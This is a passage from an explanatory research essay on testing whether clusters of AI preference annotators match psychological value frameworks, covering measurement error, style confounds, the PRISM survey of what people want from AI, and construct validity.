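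If the problem is too few choices per person, by contrast, the correlation should rise as choices are added. In the earlier example, the true correlation is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and 16 choices give a reliability of 0.4. The expected observed correlation is then 0.16 with 4 choices per person, 0.26 with 16 and 0.36 with 64. A team with 64 choices per person can discard some at random and check whether the correlation falls in this way. If it stays near zero however many choices the team uses, collecting more is unlikely to help.

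### Problems in the comparison

Suppose an algorithm finds two of Schwartz's axes but rotates them by 45 degrees. If the axes are uncorrelated and equally variable, each latent dimension will have a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both of them, even without measurement error. A researcher looking for one-to-one matches would find none, yet the two dimensions together would predict both axes perfectly. Similarly, if the number of clusters is arbitrary, requesting four instead of three will change how they match the framework but hardly change accuracy on held-out choices.

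Researchers can detect a comparison at the wrong level by reporting the correlation between countries next to the correlation within them. Wu and Bodhwani treat countries and subgroups as separate targets that each need their own evidence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

A questionnaire that works differently across groups may still correlate with people's choices almost as strongly. Suppose choices and tradition scores correlate at 0.30 within each of two equally large countries, and a poor translation raises every tradition score in one country by one standard deviation. If average choices are the same in both countries, the pooled correlation falls only to 0.27. Unequal intercepts of this kind can't explain a complete mismatch. Unequal loadings are more serious, because the questionnaire may then measure the value well in one country and badly in the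 other.

The same value can also lead to different behaviour in different places. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* gives the example of Turkey, where people value equality as much as people elsewhere do, but value gender equality less. Annotators' choice of a reply about sharing housework might therefore reveal how much they value equality in France but reveal little about this in Turkey, even if the questionnaire measured values perfectly. Researchers could check this by correlating the choice of each reply with questionnaire scores separately in each country.

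### When style stands in for a value

If a patient always chooses doctors who explain the options at length, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine, an observer can't tell which feature matters to the patient. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests what language models infer in such cases by first tying a value to a surface feature and then separating the two.

The study combined six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's values with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal language. In each test, a model read up to 40 choices by a fictional user between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that served universalism in formal language to one that served justice in informal language, so either the value or the style could explain every choice. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose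 universalism in informal language or justice in formal language. It would predict the universalism tool if it followed the value and the justice tool if it followed the style.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value in 30% of the tests on average, and every model scored below the 50% that guessing would give.

| Condition | Share of predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| All values, ordinary instructions | 30% |
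| The user preferred tradition | 51% |
| The user preferred universalism | 42% |
| The model had instructions to follow the underlying value | 33% |
| The model reasoned step by step before answering | 25% |

Under ordinary instructions, the examples supported both answers equally, so following the style wasn't a mistake. The 30% reflects the models' default in an extreme case, since values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real data. The 33% is more worrying, because those models had been told to follow the value and still usually followed the style. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble inferring a value from choices. Newer models may be better at this. The human checks also gave participants the relevant values, so we don't know how well people would do at the same task.

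The benchmark measures models, so it can't show whether annotators choose by style, but researchers can apply its design to people. If a "traditional" cluster comes from data in which traditional replies were usually longer, researchers can offer the cluster's members a short traditional reply and a long secular one. Members who switch to the secular reply were probably choosing by length.

The style may be one model's recognisable way of writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models trained on many replies from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families may reward those families' style instead of quality. A mixture of reward models could therefore produce one group that prefers Llama's style and another that prefers Gemma's. Comparing replies from a single model removes this possibility. In later turns of PRISM, both replies came from the same model, and Chen and colleagues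 found that longer replies still received higher ratings, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length, compared with 5.56 for first replies.

### What people ask of AI

Some stable clusters might reflect priorities about AI that no general value framework covers. The PRISM survey asked its 1,500 participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the answers, which averaged 40 words, using a codebook based on Schwartz's theory. They added codes for behaving like a human and for seeking a relationship with the user. One researcher coded every answer.

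| What the AI should do or be | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, friendly and caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Useful | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Restricted by guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Devout | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was by far the most common wish, at 49%. The paper lists nine values that nobody asked for, including wealth, social recognition, inner harmony and a sense of belonging, and its results table adds a tenth, democracy. Few people would think to request these from a chatbot, so the gaps don't show that participants cared little about belonging or democracy in their own lives. The question was open-ended, so participants may also have left out wishes they took for granted. The counts are approximate too, because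 a second person who coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.49).

No participant asked for an untruthful AI, but those who explained what they meant by truthfulness often disagreed. Some wanted all sides of an issue so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted reliable sources or the expert consensus. A smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. So if two people both ask for truthful answers about a disputed medical treatment, one could choose a reply that presents the expert consensus and the other a reply that gives dissenters equal space.

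When Kirk and colleagues clustered participants' descriptions of an ideal chatbot, they also got separate clusters for honesty, correct facts, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints. Merging these into a single "honesty" cluster would hide disagreements that might explain people's choices.

Annotators who want accuracy may also appear indifferent to it in preference data because they can't always recognise it. In a small sample of 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the option with the most mistakes. One participant regarded factually correct replies about Covid vaccine safety as propaganda.

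Participants also disagreed openly about human-like AI and guardrails. Those who wanted a human-like AI asked for warmth or emotional support, while opponents found such behaviour creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships. Supporters of guardrails wanted to prevent harm, while opponents called them censorship. Many answers also depended on context. For example, some participants rejected aggressive language unless the user requested it. A single weight on "human-like" or "safe" replies would not capture such conditions.

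### Values or requirements for a tool

Most of these wishes look more like requirements for a tool than values in Schwartz's sense, which hold across situations. People with almost any life goal could want a chatbot to state facts correctly, just as they could want an accurate map. The same word can also refer to opposite things. Schwartz's theory counts obedience as part of conformity, but someone who wants an obedient chatbot may want to make their own decisions, which is closer to self-direction.

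The objections to guardrails and to influencing users are better candidates for values, because participants justified them with principles that apply beyond AI, such as free speech and the right to decide for oneself. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about newspapers, teachers and search engines. People who object to persuasion in all of these settings probably hold a value rather than a view specific to AI.

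Annotators' own explanations would also help explain a mismatch. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, participants wrote criteria for what a model should do and avoid in response to particular value-sensitive prompts. OpenAI describes the trade-offs as between neutrality and guidance, empathy and directness, and caution and helpfulness, none of which is an axis in Schwartz's theory. If clusters of annotators matched such criteria but not questionnaire scores, the mismatch would probably come from their priorities about AI.

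There is little evidence so far that the wishes people state for AI predict their choices. Chen and colleagues tested whether PRISM participants preferred replies whose content resembled their own written wishes. Including this resemblance raised the accuracy of held-out predictions by 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Similarity of wording is a crude measure, though, because a reply can satisfy a wish for truthfulness without mentioning truth.

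### Matches that mislead

A match can be as misleading as a mismatch. The simplest case is a study that uses replies written from the framework itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey. To check whether a match depends on such replies, researchers can repeat the analysis with replies that people or models wrote without the framework's categories, and have raters judge the content afterwards.

Labels from language models introduce a less obvious circularity. These models were trained on a lot of text about Schwartz's theory, so a model shown the replies preferred in a cluster can easily label it "conservation". If the same model also labelled the replies, the two sets of labels may agree because they come from the same associations, even if the clusters don't reflect people's values.

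Similar descriptions are also weak evidence of similar behaviour, at least in language models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its chatbot should behave. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how training on one changed adherence to the other. The best measures based on the models' internal activations reached 0.45. People may generalise differently, but these results are a reason to compare behaviour before accepting a match between two descriptions.

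Politics can produce a match even if values and choices have no direct link. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, compared people's Schwartz scores with expert ratings of the positions of the parties they had voted for. Values shared 8% of their variance with the parties' positions on a cultural scale (a correlation of about 0.28). The scale runs from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist. If a cluster dimension reflects only cultural politics and correlates at 0.30 with the same scale, its expected correlation with values is 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.08. A study with about 1,100 people would have an 80% chance of finding even this tiny correlation statistically significant, and Community Alignment has far more annotators.

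Education could have the same effect. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's exploratory analysis, people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If graduates in a sample also scored higher on universalism, a cluster of people who preferred blunt, factual replies would appear to value universalism. Researchers should check whether the match remains among people with the same education.

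### Comparing two fallible measures

What a match means, even one that survives these checks, depends on what the questionnaire measures. Calling its scores "ground truth" implies that they are correct and only the clusters are in doubt, an assumption psychologists gave up long ago for attributes that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes such an attribute as a construct, something researchers postulate about people to explain their behavior. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

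Cronbach and Meehl imagine researchers who want to know whether the way a patient counts dots in a drawing test reveals a rigid personality. The researchers compare it with a psychiatrist's rating of the patient's rigidity. But the psychiatrist may have based that rating partly on seeing the patient straighten a crooked blotter on the desk, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If the two measures agree, they probably have something in common, but that doesn't make either one the standard for the other.

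A value questionnaire samples what people say about themselves, while AI preference data samples which of the offered replies they pick. Both contain errors, so a low correlation between them may come from errors in either one.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of predicted relationships with other things. Tradition, for example, should be higher in religious people and conflict with a desire for novelty. A cluster dimension that measures tradition should have the same relationships. Researchers could therefore gather evidence about a "traditional" cluster without a questionnaire, by checking whether its members attend religious services more often and prefer familiar recommendations to adventurous ones. Several successful predictions about different kinds of behaviour would be more convincing than one correlation.

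A new measure can eventually surpass the one first used to check it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with touch, but scientists came to trust thermometers more because they were more consistent and had more regular relationships with melting points and gas pressure. Preference data could in principle overtake questionnaires in the same way, but the preferences estimated from PRISM choices are far from consistent enough. Chen and colleagues found that participants' reasons for their choices correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between two halves of their conversations, so stated reasons may be a better starting point than choices alone.

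Cronbach and Meehl also advise against treating validity as a yes-or-no question, and show how to estimate upper and lower limits instead. Suppose that, after correction for measurement error, a cluster dimension correlates at 0.5 with the tradition questionnaire and at 0.3 with a preference for long answers. Squaring the correlations suggests that at least 25% of the dimension's reliable variation reflects tradition and at least 9% reflects something irrelevant, so tradition would account for between 25% and 91%. The lower limit is tentative, because the questionnaire and the choices may share something other than tradition.

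Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. We can't tell which is right from a single failure unless other evidence already favors one of them. If the theory is well established, researchers should give up their interpretation of the test. We therefore need to know which parts of the value frameworks are established well enough for a mismatch to count against our interpretation of the clusters.

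### The case against and the case for

Much of the evidence against using the frameworks as ground truth comes from the replication studies. Most of the questionnaires don't support comparisons of average scores across many countries, and neighbouring values often merge. *Clusters of cultures* quotes Schwartz's own rule that values with different meanings in different cultures "should not be used in cross-cultural comparison". More generally, Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

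Rival frameworks also make it hard to treat any single one as ground truth. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compared Schwartz's 19 values with the functional theory and social value orientation. The functional theory sorts 18 values into six types, with reliabilities from 0.56 to 0.69. Social value orientation has people divide points between themselves and a stranger, a task closer to choosing between replies than a rating scale is. Clusters could fail to match one of these frameworks but match another. Rival frameworks don't always contradict each other, though. Some axes of Schwartz's theory and the Inglehart-Welzel map, for example, describe much the same differences at a different angle.

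The broadest oppositions between values recur across studies, which supports the frameworks. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the predicted order of values in their pooled data, and the opposition between openness and conservation was on average the strongest in Rudnev and colleagues' samples.

Values are also related to what people do. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen preregistered their hypotheses and tested them on 20,464 people. Universalism had the clearest links with voting. Values shared 8% of their variance with parties' cultural positions, 4% with their economic positions and 1% with voting for populists. The links were stronger among more educated people and in western Europe than in post-communist countries. These effects are modest even though values ought to matter a great deal in voting, so we should expect weaker ones when someone chooses between two recipes.

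The evidence linking values to behaviour is stronger for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* reports that an early study by Bardi and Schwartz linked tradition strongly to matching behaviour but security only marginally. Much of this research also relies on self-reported behaviour. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values are more closely related to self-reports than to actual behaviour or other people's reports, partly because people want to appear consistent. Choices between AI replies are actual behaviour, so they should also correlate less with values than self-reports do.

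No framework is accurate enough to serve as ground truth for clusters of annotators, but a few broad dimensions are established well enough that a failure to match them would be informative.

### Which dimensions can bear a test

The grades below reflect how consistently researchers have found each dimension among individuals and how well its questionnaire works in different groups. The boundaries between grades are a matter of judgement.

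| Grade | Dimensions | What a failed match would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Openness against conservation; social against personal focus; acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality | Rejecting that label for the clusters |
| Conditional | Growth against self-protection; self-transcendence against self-enhancement; tradition; universalism; individualizing against binding foundations | Rejecting the label in populations where the questionnaire works well |
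| Countries only | The two Inglehart-Welzel axes; individualism | A conclusion about countries, if the study includes enough of them |
| Unsuitable | Achievement as distinct from power; humility; fine distinctions between moral foundations across cultures; Hofstede's masculinity and uncertainty avoidance | No conclusion about the clusters |

If the clusters fail to match a strong dimension, the failure is informative only if the replies differed on that dimension and each person made enough choices. If so, a developer should stop calling the clusters "conservative" or "open to change", because the label is wrong whether the clustering missed the value or people who hold it don't apply it to chatbots. Only a model trained to predict the questionnaire scores directly from the choices could help tell these explanations apart. Whichever explanation it supported, the result would not show that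 annotators lack the value or that the clusters are unreal.

The questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality are in the strong group because they work similarly in many countries, but they are narrow and closely tied to politics. If the clusters failed to match them, the result would be fairly easy to interpret, but a match might reflect only political identity.

Before looking for a conditional dimension in the clusters, researchers have to show that it exists among their own annotators. Growth against self-protection is a reasonable target in Austria but a poor one in Turkey, where it hardly appeared in questionnaire answers. If a dimension doesn't appear in the annotators' questionnaire answers, researchers should expect it to be missing from the clusters too. The two groups of moral foundations need the same check, since they were clear in the Norwegian data but weak in the Ghanaian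 data.

For the country-level dimensions, the number of countries matters more than the number of annotators. Community Alignment covers five countries, and a correlation across five countries has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Failing to recover the dimensions in that dataset would therefore be almost no evidence against the Inglehart-Welzel map, and failing to recover them among individuals within one country would be even weaker evidence.

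Failing to recover the unsuitable dimensions can't count against a set of clusters. If an algorithm groups people who value achievement with people who value power, the questionnaire data support the same merger in more than half of the 49 cultural groups. A match with an unsuitable dimension would be just as hard to interpret. If a cluster's members scored high on Hofstede's masculinity, we still wouldn't know what they had in common, because later researchers could not find a coherent dimension behind those scores.
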